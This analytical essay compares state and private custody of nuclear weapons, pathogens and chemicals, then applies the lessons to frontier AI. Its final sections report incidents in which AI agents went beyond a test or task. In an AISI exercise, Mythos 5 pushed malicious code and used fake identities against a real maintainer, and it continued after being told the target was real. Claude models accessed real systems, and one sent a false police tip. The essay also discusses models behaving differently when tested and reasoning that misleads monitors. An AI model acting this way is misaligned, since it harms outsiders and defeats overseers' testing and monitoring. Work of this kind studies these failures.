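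For a false warning to start a nuclear war under the American system, it would have to lead to a threat assessment conference, then a missile attack conference, and finally a launch order from the president. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses figures from 1977 to 1983, when the first step happened six times in seven years, or about 0.86 times a year. Nobody has good figures for the other two steps. If each had a 2 percent chance of following the one before, mistaken launches would occur at a rate of 0.86 × 0.02 × 0.02 per year, or about once in 2,900 years.

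This multiplication is correct only if the steps are independent, but a crisis could make both later steps more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the last two steps has a 50 percent chance during one week of nuclear crisis a year and a 1 percent chance the rest of the year. The average for each step is still about 2 percent. But the chance that both follow a given alarm rises from 0.04 percent to about 0.5 percent, nearly all of it from the crisis week, and the expected rate rises to once in about 230 years.

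Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, lost in 1986. Each of its booster joints had two rubber seals so that the second could hold if the first failed, but the first seal's failure led to the second's. Having a backup had also made managers more willing to launch in cold weather. At Goldsboro, the breakup of the aircraft likewise defeated several of the bomb's safeguards together.

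Barrett and colleagues partly deal with this problem by modeling crises separately from calm periods. Their median estimate of the chance of a mistaken American or Russian launch is 0.9 percent a year, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. The top of that range is just below the 8 percent upper limit they get from 37 years without such a war alone.

The weakest input is the chance that a leader would launch. By their count, only one alarm had reached a leader, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and Podvig doubts that it reached Yeltsin that day. For events that have never happened, their method starts by treating every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. One alarm without a launch would then give an average estimate of a one in three chance of launch, which comes mostly from the starting assumption.

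The model is more useful for comparing remedies, because an error in the chance of a launch affects both sides of a comparison. In the model, the median risk would fall by about two-thirds if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. RAND, an American research institute, wrote in 2016 that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

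### How many accidents?

The official American list of nuclear weapons accidents covers 1950 to 1980, and the Pentagon has added nothing since. *"Broken Arrow" Events*, from A People's Atlas of Nuclear Colorado, reproduces the list's definition of an accident, which includes fires, conventional explosions, contamination, theft, loss and any public hazard, "actual or implied". The Pentagon acknowledged that there had been other incidents that it did not class as accidents.

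Eric Schlosser, the journalist who obtained the Goldsboro verdict, calls the figure of 32 "completely arbitrary" in Drollette's (2023) *Interview with Eric Schlosser*. By his count, 16 of the listed accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion, in some cases because the bomb had no nuclear core. Some more dangerous events are missing from the list. In January 1961, an F-100 fighter at Lakenheath, an American air base in England, dropped its fuel tanks by mistake as the pilot started the engine. Burning fuel engulfed the hydrogen bomb under the plane, but firefighters put out the flames before the bomb's conventional explosive went off. The American and British governments both denied that the accident had happened.

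Schlosser also obtained a Pentagon document that lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents from 1957 to 1967. Many were trivial. But Sandia's Peurifoy and Stevens had never seen the document until Schlosser showed it to them, and it upset them.

| Count | Period | What it includes | 95% upper limit per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon list: 32 | 1950–80 | Official accidents | 9% |
| Schlosser's subset: 16 | 1950–80 | Listed accidents that he does not rule out as nuclear risks | 17% |
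| Sandia: 272 | 1950–68 | Bombs involved in impacts | 1.1% |
| Pentagon document: about 1,000 | 1957–67 | Accidents and incidents | 0.3% |
| GAO: 233 | 1965–83 | Navy incidents | 1.3% |
| Greenpeace: 383 | 1965–77 | Accidents by its own count | 0.8% |

These totals can't be added together because they overlap and count different things. A longer list of accidents lowers the upper limit on the risk per event, but it doesn't show that the weapons were safer. Sandia's 272 bombs in 19 years come to about 14 a year, and a limit of 1.1 percent for each bomb gives a limit of roughly 16 percent a year. The rule of three gives the same annual limit for 19 years without a catastrophe, without counting any accidents. More accidents add useful evidence only if they were severe enough to test the safeguards, and a dented casing in a warehouse probably wasn't.

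Outsiders have no comparable lists for the other nuclear states. The Soviet Union had a high rate of industrial accidents, so Schlosser reasonably suspects that it also had a number of serious weapons accidents, but we can't tell from this how many.

### Missing records and missing observers

Secrecy creates a selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes are more likely than others to be observed or recorded. A state that hides its accidents looks more careful than one that publishes them. A full nuclear explosion would be hard to hide because instruments in other countries would detect it. Biological accidents are easier to hide or dispute. As long as nobody can rule out a laboratory origin for COVID-19, it is uncertain whether state custody of pathogens has avoided a catastrophe.

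Another selection effect arises because some catastrophes would leave nobody to record them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) illustrates this with a giant volcanic eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period and that humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving. Of 100 planets like Earth, about 50 would have an eruption, and people would survive on five of those. People would also survive on the 50 planets without one. Only five of the 55 inhabited planets, or about 9 percent, would therefore have an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 50 percent.

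If P is the chance of a disaster and Q is the chance that humanity survives it, the chance that survivors find the disaster in their past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). When Q is zero, survivors never find one, however likely it was, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history can give no confidence about events that would certainly end humanity. Their paper mostly covers natural disasters, although it also lists nuclear war among the threats to humanity's survival.

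Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that survival is itself evidence that the danger is low. The factor of 5.5 is correct for someone who already knows that the chance of an eruption is 50 percent. Someone trying to estimate that chance must also consider how likely survival would have been at each rate. Humanity would have a 0.25 percent chance of surviving ten periods if the chance of an eruption in each period were 50 percent, and a 43 percent chance if it were one in eleven. A long history of survival therefore favors the lower rate, and Thomas shows that this effect cancels out the factor of 5.5.

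Thomas compares this to flipping a coin beside a dog that sometimes barks at heads. Once the owner has counted the heads, the dog's silence gives no further evidence about whether the coin is fair. The argument is convincing for this simple model, though Thomas expects controversy over how people should reason from their own existence.

The dispute hardly affects estimates of accidental explosions, because many people would have survived an explosion at Goldsboro to record it. It matters more for all-out nuclear war. But even if such a war had a 50% chance of ending humanity, the formula from Ćirković and colleagues would at most double the estimated risk. Dynomight argues in *datasets that change the odds you exist* that 62 years without nuclear war should modestly lower estimates of the risk, for ordinary statistical reasons. Someone who has juggled chainsaws for a few months without an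 accident has some evidence that it is safe, but not enough to outweigh the good reasons to think it is dangerous.

### Normal accidents or high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. He argued that major accidents are almost inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that a failure can spread before anyone can stop it. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a US government summary of his book, explains that such systems become more likely to have a major accident over time, whatever safety measures people add. Extra safety devices can increase the danger by making the system more complex.

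High reliability theory is more hopeful. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where accidents are rare despite constant danger. They attributed this to backup people and equipment, close attention to small problems, leaders who put safety first, and authority for the people on the spot to act. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

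Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces, using formerly classified archives, in *The Limits of Safety*, which Princeton University Press published in 1993. These forces had money, discipline and every reason to be careful, so high reliability theory should have worked well for them. Sagan found many close calls instead:

- *The wrong alarm.* During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring rang the alarm for war instead. Pilots were taking nuclear-armed fighters to the runway when an officer drove out, flashing his lights, to stop them. The intruder was a bear.
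- *The dangerous backup.* The B-52 that crashed near Thule in 1968 was there to keep watch on the base's missile-warning radar, so that commanders could tell a communications fault from an attack. If one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion near the base, commanders could have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, just as they would in a Soviet attack.

Sagan also found that secrecy and fear of blame kept the armed forces from learning from such events. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better, and that good luck and individual common sense had helped prevent something worse.

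Leveson and colleagues reply that the near-misses Sagan describes could equally show how well defended the system was. They also note that Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft in his most dangerous category, although airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled some systems were partly by how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

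The absence of an accidental nuclear detonation is weaker evidence against Perrow than it seems, because 60 years without one are compatible with a risk of up to about 5 percent a year. But his theory is also hard to refute, since it gives no date by which an accident should have happened. Near-misses are a better test, because researchers can check whether backups worked and whether the same faults recurred. Sagan has the stronger case about the Cold War on that evidence, though he doesn't show that a nuclear accident was inevitable.

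High reliability theory has a selection problem of its own. Its researchers chose organizations with good safety records, so they could not tell whether others with the same habits had done worse. They also watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when commanders could cancel flights in bad weather. A sailor's authority to call off a landing works because calling one off is almost always safe. A missile crew has no equally safe choice, because refusing a valid launch order is also a failure under the always/never dilemma.

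Leveson and colleagues think engineers rely too much on backups and should remove hazards where they can. Ending airborne alert removed one such hazard, because a bomb that stays on the ground can't fall from a bomber that breaks up in flight, however unreliable the bomb's switches are. In *On the Brink*, a review of Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, Sagan argues that no nuclear policy requires keeping more than a thousand weapons "on a hair trigger". Taking weapons off alert would reduce the danger even if nobody worked out how large it was.

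## Where state custody has held, and how private holders compare

Many of the best results in state custody came from moving or destroying weapons or their material, which goes further than taking weapons off alert. The oldest success, by contrast, involves weapons that states kept.

### No stolen bombs

States have built more than 125,000 nuclear weapons since 1945, and no theft of a complete one is publicly known. Guards, coded locks and the two-person rule all help. So does numbering each bomb, because the next inventory will show if one is missing.

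Weapons material is harder to count. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a nuclear institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time. The institute expected to lose a few percent of its uranium in processing, and Smirnov kept his thefts within that allowance. Police caught him by chance while arresting his neighbors over stolen batteries.

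Outsiders can't directly check that no nuclear bomb is missing, and a state that had lost one would have good reason to keep quiet. In 1997 Alexander Lebed, a former head of Russia's Security Council, claimed that dozens of suitcase-sized bombs were unaccounted for, which the Russian government denied. In the almost thirty years since, nobody has used such a bomb or shown one to a buyer, which is fairly good evidence that Lebed was wrong. The cost of guarding nuclear weapons is spread across military budgets, and there is no reliable total.

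### Nunn–Lugar and Project Sapphire

After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, many in the US Congress feared that the Soviet Union would lose control of its arsenal. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded their colleagues to authorize up to $400 million from the defense budget to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. The money paid for work such as cutting up missiles and submarines. The Energy Department ran a parallel effort to protect nuclear material with fences, tamper-evident seals and computerized inventories. That effort received about $6.4 billion between 1993 and 2014, some of it for work in other countries.

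DTRA, the Pentagon agency in charge, kept a running tally. Its *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) lists 7,616 warheads deactivated, or 82 percent of the target. "Deactivated" means removed from a missile or bomber, and American inspectors did not watch Russia dismantle the warheads. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia.

Security at Russian sites clearly improved, but nobody outside Russia knows how much of the improvement has lasted. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) compared American ratings of how well 25 sites could maintain their new systems, and found that the number of low ratings fell by roughly half between 2010 and about 2014. But Russia never let the Americans into major facilities in three closed cities, and in December 2014 it ended nearly all cooperation, leaving one site with several kilometers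 of unfinished fencing and sensors. Experts told GAO that protection against outsiders had probably lasted, but they doubted that the sites were well protected against insiders.

The program's best-known operation began with a tip from the uranium's holder, the Ulba plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The plant had made fuel for Soviet submarines, and almost 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was left there when the Soviet Union broke up. *Project Sapphire* (Kassenova, 2022) recounts that the plant was nearly bankrupt and the uranium had little protection. Kazakhstan's leaders didn't want nuclear weapons, so in September 1993 the plant's director quietly approached Andy Weber, an American diplomat. In December a messenger brought Weber a note: "U235, 90 percent, 600 kilos." That was enough for about 20 bombs, yet Washington took no action for a month.

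From October 14 to November 11, 1994, a team of 31 Americans packed the uranium into 448 containers, according to the National Security Archive (2014). Trucks carried it to the airport over black ice, and Air Force planes flew it to the United States. Most estimates of what Kazakhstan received in return range from $10 million to $30 million, partly in equipment. RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* reports that Kazakhstan has since offered to store Iran's enriched uranium at the same plant.

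American laboratories could weigh and test the uranium that arrived, so its removal is beyond doubt. But Soviet plants kept no precise figures for their nuclear material, so nobody can be sure that none had disappeared earlier. Kassenova thinks Russia's nuclear officials may have forgotten about the uranium. If so, Sapphire was a case of the American and Kazakh governments securing material that Russia had failed to keep track of.

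### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had completed six, with a seventh under construction, when President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in February 1990. The Cold War was ending, the threat from Cuban troops in Angola had receded, and the bombs had become a diplomatic liability. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee in charge of dismantling them, put the cost of the whole program at under about $200 million but gave no separate figure for the dismantling.

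Workers removed the uranium, cast it into ingots and returned it to the state's nuclear research center. An independent auditor confirmed that it all arrived. Stumpf describes the dismantling as essentially complete by July 1991, when South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars it from having nuclear weapons. But Kelley, an American weapons engineer who examined the designs for the IAEA, writes in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) that, apart from the removed uranium, the bombs stayed intact until 1993 in case the government wanted to restart the program. He says workers then destroyed the other parts haphazardly.

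De Klerk did not tell Parliament about the bombs until March 1993. The treaty did not require South Africa to disclose a program it had already ended, and Stumpf defends the delay on those grounds. But inspectors were already suspicious of the large stock of weapons-grade uranium, the press had reported leaks, and the African National Congress was accusing the government of hiding material, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. De Klerk acknowledged that the accusations were turning into a campaign.

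To check that South Africa had hidden no uranium, inspectors had to reconstruct two decades of production at its enrichment plant. They compared the uranium that went in with the enriched product and the leftovers. The leftovers filled more than 270 cylinders and contained far more of the bomb-usable isotope in total than the weapons did. If they held 2,000 kilograms of it, a 3 percent measurement error would be 60 kilograms, which is more than the roughly 55 kilograms of enriched uranium each bomb needed.

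In 1992 the inspectors reported "apparent discrepancies", according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. The figures for highly enriched uranium became consistent in 1993, after South Africa admitted how much it had used in weapons. The IAEA did not fully clear the country until 2010. South Africa had destroyed many program records, and the IAEA then lost most of its own. Kelley reports that some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the following year.

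South Africa's nuclear disarmament is still one of the best-verified cases, because inspectors had wide access and the government wanted them to succeed. South Africa also ended a chemical and biological weapons program, but no international inspectors verified that it had ended.

### The end of the declared chemical stockpiles

On July 7, 2023, workers in Kentucky destroyed the last munition in the declared American chemical stockpile, a rocket filled with sarin. The United States had declared nearly 30,000 metric tons when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. OPCW (2023) announced that the treaty's inspectorate had verified the destruction of 72,304 metric tons worldwide.

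The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons about sixteen years after the original deadline. The work cost roughly $40 billion, while the Army had expected in the 1980s to spend less than $2 billion. Part of the delay came from opposition by people who lived near the depots. The Army wanted to burn the weapons, and Kentucky residents fought for years to have the agent neutralized with chemicals instead. Craig Williams, who led the citizens' commission there, said the main challenge was persuading the military to change its method (Rozei, 2023, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*).

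Inspectors can confirm that a state destroyed the weapons it declared, but it is much harder to show that it declared them all. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, and many governments accuse Russia of keeping a secret stockpile. The American declaration has drawn far less suspicion.

In the Kazakh, South African and American cases, the holder no longer wanted what it had. That made it much easier to be honest and accept outside help, so we can learn less from these cases about a state that still wants its weapons.

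### Four private or mixed cases

Private companies have handled hazards that come close to those in weapons programs. Four cases are well documented.

In April 1955 American children began receiving Jonas Salk's new polio vaccine, which contained virus killed with formaldehyde. A federal office had licensed it within hours of the announcement that it worked. Some batches from Cutter Laboratories, a California company, contained live virus, which caused about 40,000 mild cases of polio, paralyzed roughly 200 people and killed ten. Cutter had found live virus in several earlier batches and thrown them out, but the rules did not require it to tell the government. Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had seen Cutter's vaccine paralyze monkeys the year before, but her superiors did not act on her warning.

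Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) processed government uranium in Apollo, Pennsylvania. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) found that the company could not account for roughly 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Some CIA officials came to believe that the uranium had gone to Israel's weapons program. The company's founder, Zalman Shapiro, denied this, and prosecutors never charged anyone. The uranium may have ended up in pipes, floors and waste, and later owners of the plant also lost some. The AEC had assumed that companies would guard uranium carefully if they had to pay for losses, but the price was tiny compared with the harm that a bomb's worth of stolen uranium could do.

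Bhopal was much deadlier. On the night of December 2–3, 1984, water got into a tank at a pesticide plant in the Indian city, and about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate gas escaped. The plant made this chemical from phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War. The refrigeration unit was off, and the flare that should have burned escaping gas was disconnected. Official counts of the dead rose from about 2,300 to more than 5,000, and other estimates are far higher. Union Carbide, the American parent company, blamed sabotage by a worker. Sabotage would not explain why the safety equipment was out of use. The company's engineers had warned in 1982 that a serious release was possible.

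Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, made plutonium cores for American bombs. Dow Chemical ran it under contract until 1975, and Rockwell International ran it after that. The Energy Department argued that hazardous-waste law did not apply to its weapons plants, until a federal court ruled against it in 1984. In June 1989 FBI and environmental agents raided the plant, and in 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes. The grand jury had also wanted to indict individuals, including Energy Department officials, but prosecutors refused.

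| Case | Who decided | Who paid | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter, 1955 | The company, under a federal license | Cutter and its insurers, about $3 million | About two weeks after licensing |
| NUMEC, 1965 | The company, under AEC supervision | NUMEC, about $1.1 million for the uranium | Suspicion of theft: over ten years later |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary | Union Carbide, $470 million; survivors bore much of the rest | At once |
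| Rocky Flats | Government set output; contractors ran the plant | Rockwell, an $18.5 million fine; taxpayers, about $7 billion for clean-up | Major fire of 1957: about 13 years later |

Rockwell's fine was a record for hazardous waste, but it was smaller than the bonuses the company had earned for running the plant. Under this mix of public and private custody, the contractor kept much of the reward while the public bore most of the cost. NNSA still has about 40 contractor employees for each federal one, according to GAO's latest figures.

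### Testing four explanations

The accident at the privately run Bhopal plant killed far more people than any known accident in a state weapons program. This suggests that state ownership is not the main cause of failure, and it shows that private ownership does not protect against catastrophe. Ownership matters more for what happens afterward. Three years after the Cutter polio vaccinations, a jury found that the company had not been negligent but still made it pay damages. American uranium miners could not sue the government and waited until 1990 for compensation. A company also cannot classify the evidence against it, as a government can.

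Secrecy explains long delays in disclosure better than it explains accidents. Cutter and Bhopal were not secret sites, and they failed anyway. People in Bhopal knew within hours where the gas had come from, while the public waited 13 years for a reliable account of the Soviet leak at Sverdlovsk. Rocky Flats helps separate the effect of secrecy from that of ownership, because a private company ran it and the 1957 fire still stayed largely hidden until independent scientists found plutonium in the soil nearby. The comparison between Bhopal and Sverdlovsk is imperfect because India had a free press and the Soviet Union did not, and because gas that burns people's eyes is easier to trace than invisible spores.

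Production pressure is harder to test because it is present almost everywhere. Cutter was rushing out a vaccine that parents were desperate for, and Rocky Flats had quotas for bomb cores. At Bhopal, by contrast, the pesticide was selling badly and managers were cutting costs. States also produced weapons at full speed for decades without any known theft of a bomb. Pressure to save time or money probably makes failures more likely, but these cases can't show by how much.

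Cutter, NUMEC and Bhopal all had outside inspectors, but the inspectors were weak. Those overseeing Cutter could license a vaccine without seeing the failed batches, and those overseeing NUMEC worked for an agency that also promoted the nuclear industry. The Indian state where Bhopal lies had only about 15 factory inspectors for thousands of plants. After the Cutter incident, the government tightened testing and supervision, and the killed vaccine caused no similar outbreak again, though better manufacturing methods also made it safer. At Rocky Flats, the owner, the type of work and the secrecy had stayed much the same for decades. In the 1980s, people outside the Energy Department gained the legal power to enforce the law there, and production stopped within months of the raid. These cases therefore support having a safety inspector who can demand records and stop work more than they support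 a change of owner.

These four companies don't give a failure rate for private holders, because they are famous for what went wrong. Many others have handled dangerous germs and chemicals for decades without a disaster. Private firms have also almost never held weapons of mass destruction on their own. The clearest example of a private group that did is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It made the gas to kill people, so its record can't show how carefully an ordinary company would guard such a weapon.

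## Which of these failures could recur with frontier AI

Unlike nuclear weapons, frontier AI began in private companies, which still hold nearly all of it. A government that wanted custody would have to take over a working technology and probably take on many of the people who run it. Whether it should is a separate question from what could go wrong if it did.

### How AI differs from a weapon

A trained AI model consists of numbers called model weights, and whoever copies them has the model. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would fit on a portable hard drive. The owner would still have the original and might not notice the theft. Nobody could recall the copies, just as the NSA could not recall its leaked hacking tools.

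A thief with a bomb design still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and frontier AI has no ingredient as scarce as those. Advanced computer chips come closest, because training a new model takes huge numbers of them. Some of the studies in Hatz's review therefore propose controlling chips much as inspectors control uranium, though one notes that the comparison is limited because chips are not radioactive and are harder to detect. Someone with stolen or published weights can also skip the training, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips.

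AI companies sell access to their models and sometimes publish the weights. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes two experts who find "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a technology in the nuclear world. She points out that most of the harm would come after release, when people misuse the model. A state custodian could prevent this by withholding the models from the public, but it would then give up much of their value.

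These differences matter most for remedies that depend on a physical object, such as counting bombs or flying uranium out of Kazakhstan, and less for failures that start with people hurrying, cutting corners or hiding mistakes. Even for these failures, some researchers in Hatz's review warn against reading too much into nuclear history, because it happened only once.

### A government test that went wrong

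The most direct evidence of how a state body handles frontier AI comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise on a simulated network 122 times, with seven models acting as agents, which means they worked through the task on their own.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of those runs and took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5, a Claude model from the American company Anthropic, took 17 of them, and a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

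The agents did not have to break out of anything. AISI had deliberately given them open internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised by the lack of network restrictions and found the outcome "entirely unsurprising". AISI also admitted to several faults of its own:

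- In a number of runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going outside the exercise.
- Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the runs as they happened.
- AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

Officials in the 1950s made a similar mistake when they gave assurances about bomb safety without allowing for the new sealed-pit design.

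The unauthorized actions began on July 25. On July 28 a general security alarm detected unusual data leaving a test system, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI reported on August 4 that it had found no evidence of real-world harm, but that in several cases harm had been avoided only narrowly and because people were alert. This was an accident, but probably not a near-catastrophe. AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), indicates that the project's releases had only a few downloads, so a successful attack might not have reached many people.

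### No equivalent of a fire test

Sandia's engineers could heat a warhead's safety parts and see which failed first. Tests of an AI model could be less reliable because the model, unlike a warhead part, might behave better when it is being tested.

Järviniemi and colleagues rebuilt the July situation as a simulation with no internet connection. They added up to 16 corrections to Mythos 5's notes, suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack in every run, although it usually agreed, when asked separately, that this would harm a real person. When they also added an instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

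Five other models, including two from OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would do harm. The result depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behavior in just three models, all from Anthropic. Still, a custodian who judged a model's safety by its answers could be badly wrong.

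Watching what a model does is better, but it has a similar weakness, because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Opus 5.5, a newer model, never continued the attack. The researchers think this may be partly because it more often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a safety test. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognized simulations too often for them to trust the results.

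Repeating the test would not solve this. If a model passed all 25 runs, its failure rate could still be up to 12 percent by the rule of three. Showing that it met the one-in-a-million standard for warheads would take about three million clean runs, and the result would hold only if the model behaved the same way in tests as in real use. Weapons engineers could rely on component tests instead of counting clean runs, but nobody can yet reliably predict a model's behavior by examining its weights.

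The weapons engineers' advantage was limited, since reviewers in the 1970s still could not predict when an accident would set off a weapon. AI researchers also have an advantage, because they can replay an incident from saved records and change one detail at a time. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 225 trials on each of ten models, whereas weapons engineers could not repeat the B-52 breakup over Goldsboro to measure how often the switch would hold.

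A government in a race might not wait for better tests. Hatz describes a model of technology races in which closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can increase the risk if it encourages a country to deploy sooner. The always/never dilemma could also return. AISI turned off the filters for a test, but a defense ministry that wanted to use a model for hacking would need them off in normal use.

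### Escapes and stolen copies

Laboratories in Beijing and at Dugway lost control of germs that their staff believed were dead. Anthropic had a comparable failure with tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real external systems. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup left it connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company blamed a misunderstanding with the partner.

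In these cases, only the models' actions got out, while the weights stayed with Anthropic, which could have stopped the models at any time. The SARS virus, by contrast, kept spreading after it left the institute in Beijing. If the weights escaped, through theft or because an agent copied them to another computer, stopping the original would no longer be enough.

Insider theft is probably the weapons failure that carries over most directly. In a study that Hatz reviews, Toby Ord argues that even security as tight as at Los Alamos would not stop the key ideas behind advanced AI from leaking. Rivals would stay close behind, so a leading country could not count on its lead giving it time to work on safety. An inventory would not help much, because copying a file, like stealing a trace of anthrax, does not show up in the count.

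Some protections should still work. Vetting and the two-person rule don't depend on what people are guarding. A thief has to move a very large file, and an alarm for unusual outgoing data, like the one that alerted AISI, might catch that. Coded locks are harder to adapt to AI. The filters that AISI turned off were separate from the model, and someone who had the weights could run the model without them.

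A stolen model that could help someone make a biological weapon this year could still do so in ten years, just as a bomb built from a 1945 design would still destroy a city. This is true even though stolen weights lose some of their value as better models appear.

### False alarms and false reassurance

In November 1979 a computer presented simulated missiles as real. Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake and treated real people as simulated. In some answers it took the year, 2026, as evidence that its surroundings were artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the clearly invalid arguments all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They suspect that training may have rewarded conclusions that help a model finish its task, but they did not test this.

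NORAD's duty officers could check their screens against radar. Someone supervising an AI agent often has to rely on its written reasoning, which may repeat the agent's mistake. Anthropic's monitoring software would probably not have flagged one of the company's earlier incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. A government that used such agents in intelligence or military hacking could therefore receive false reassurance as well as false warnings.

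False warnings could also concern a rival's AI. Hatz summarizes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which countries deter each other from seizing a decisive lead by threatening to attack AI infrastructure. This requires each country to have a good idea of how advanced the others' AI is. A country with faulty intelligence might attack a data center to stop a breakthrough that was not happening. Officials would probably have days or weeks to check a warning, instead of the minutes they have in a nuclear alert, but they could not use radar to confirm it.

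### Hidden programs and harm to citizens

Biopreparat could hide behind equipment that also had civilian uses, and data centers have even more civilian uses. A large data center is hard to conceal because it needs so much power and equipment, but an outsider can't tell from the building what the chips are computing. Most of the researchers Hatz reviews consider verification very difficult for this reason. One of them, Mauricio Baker, is more hopeful. He thinks inspectors could make the problem no harder than the ones they have handled with nuclear weapons, if they focus on chips and start developing the methods early.

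No treaty forbids states from training powerful models, so a secret AI program today would not violate one, unlike the Soviet bioweapons program. It might also be harder to expose, because if AI agents did most of the research, fewer people would know enough to reveal it the way Pasechnik revealed Biopreparat.

Governments may be more tempted to deliberately harm their citizens with AI than with nuclear weapons. A government can do very little with a nuclear bomb to control its own population, but it could use AI every day to read messages, track people or write propaganda. The radiation programs also needed human staff, who sometimes objected. Hanford's manager warned that his safety staff would resist a second Green Run. An AI model might also refuse an order, but a government that held the weights could retrain it to comply.

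Gibbons worries about leaving such decisions to one person, whether a president with sole authority over nuclear weapons or the head of an AI company. Moving a model from a company to a government would change who decides but would not by itself give anyone else a say.

The British test affected people who had never agreed to take part, but it was unlike the plutonium injections because AISI did not intend to involve them. AISI also worked with GitHub, the website that hosted the software project, to notify the users Mythos 5 had contacted.

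### Reporting the bad news

Officials hid radiation injuries because they feared lawsuits and bad publicity, and people who run AI systems have the same reasons to keep quiet. Outsiders may also have less evidence of an AI failure, because most of it is in computer logs that belong to whoever holds the system. If the project is classified, the public might never see those logs.

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed more unwanted behavior in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. The company said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request, and explained why, so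 withholding them was ordinary secrecy.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," it wrote, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the message before detectives saw it.

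Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News) reports that the company told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, 2026). Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so the case is closer to Dugway's unnoticed live anthrax than to a cover-up. The White House responded to the company's disclosures with a reporting mandate for AI, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

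| Incident | Who ran the model | Started | Discovered | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British hacking exercise | AISI | July 25, 2026 | July 28 | August 4 |
| One of Anthropic's four test incidents | Anthropic | January 2026 | August | September 9 |
| False police tip | Anthropic | July 18, 2026 | More than two months later | October 9 |

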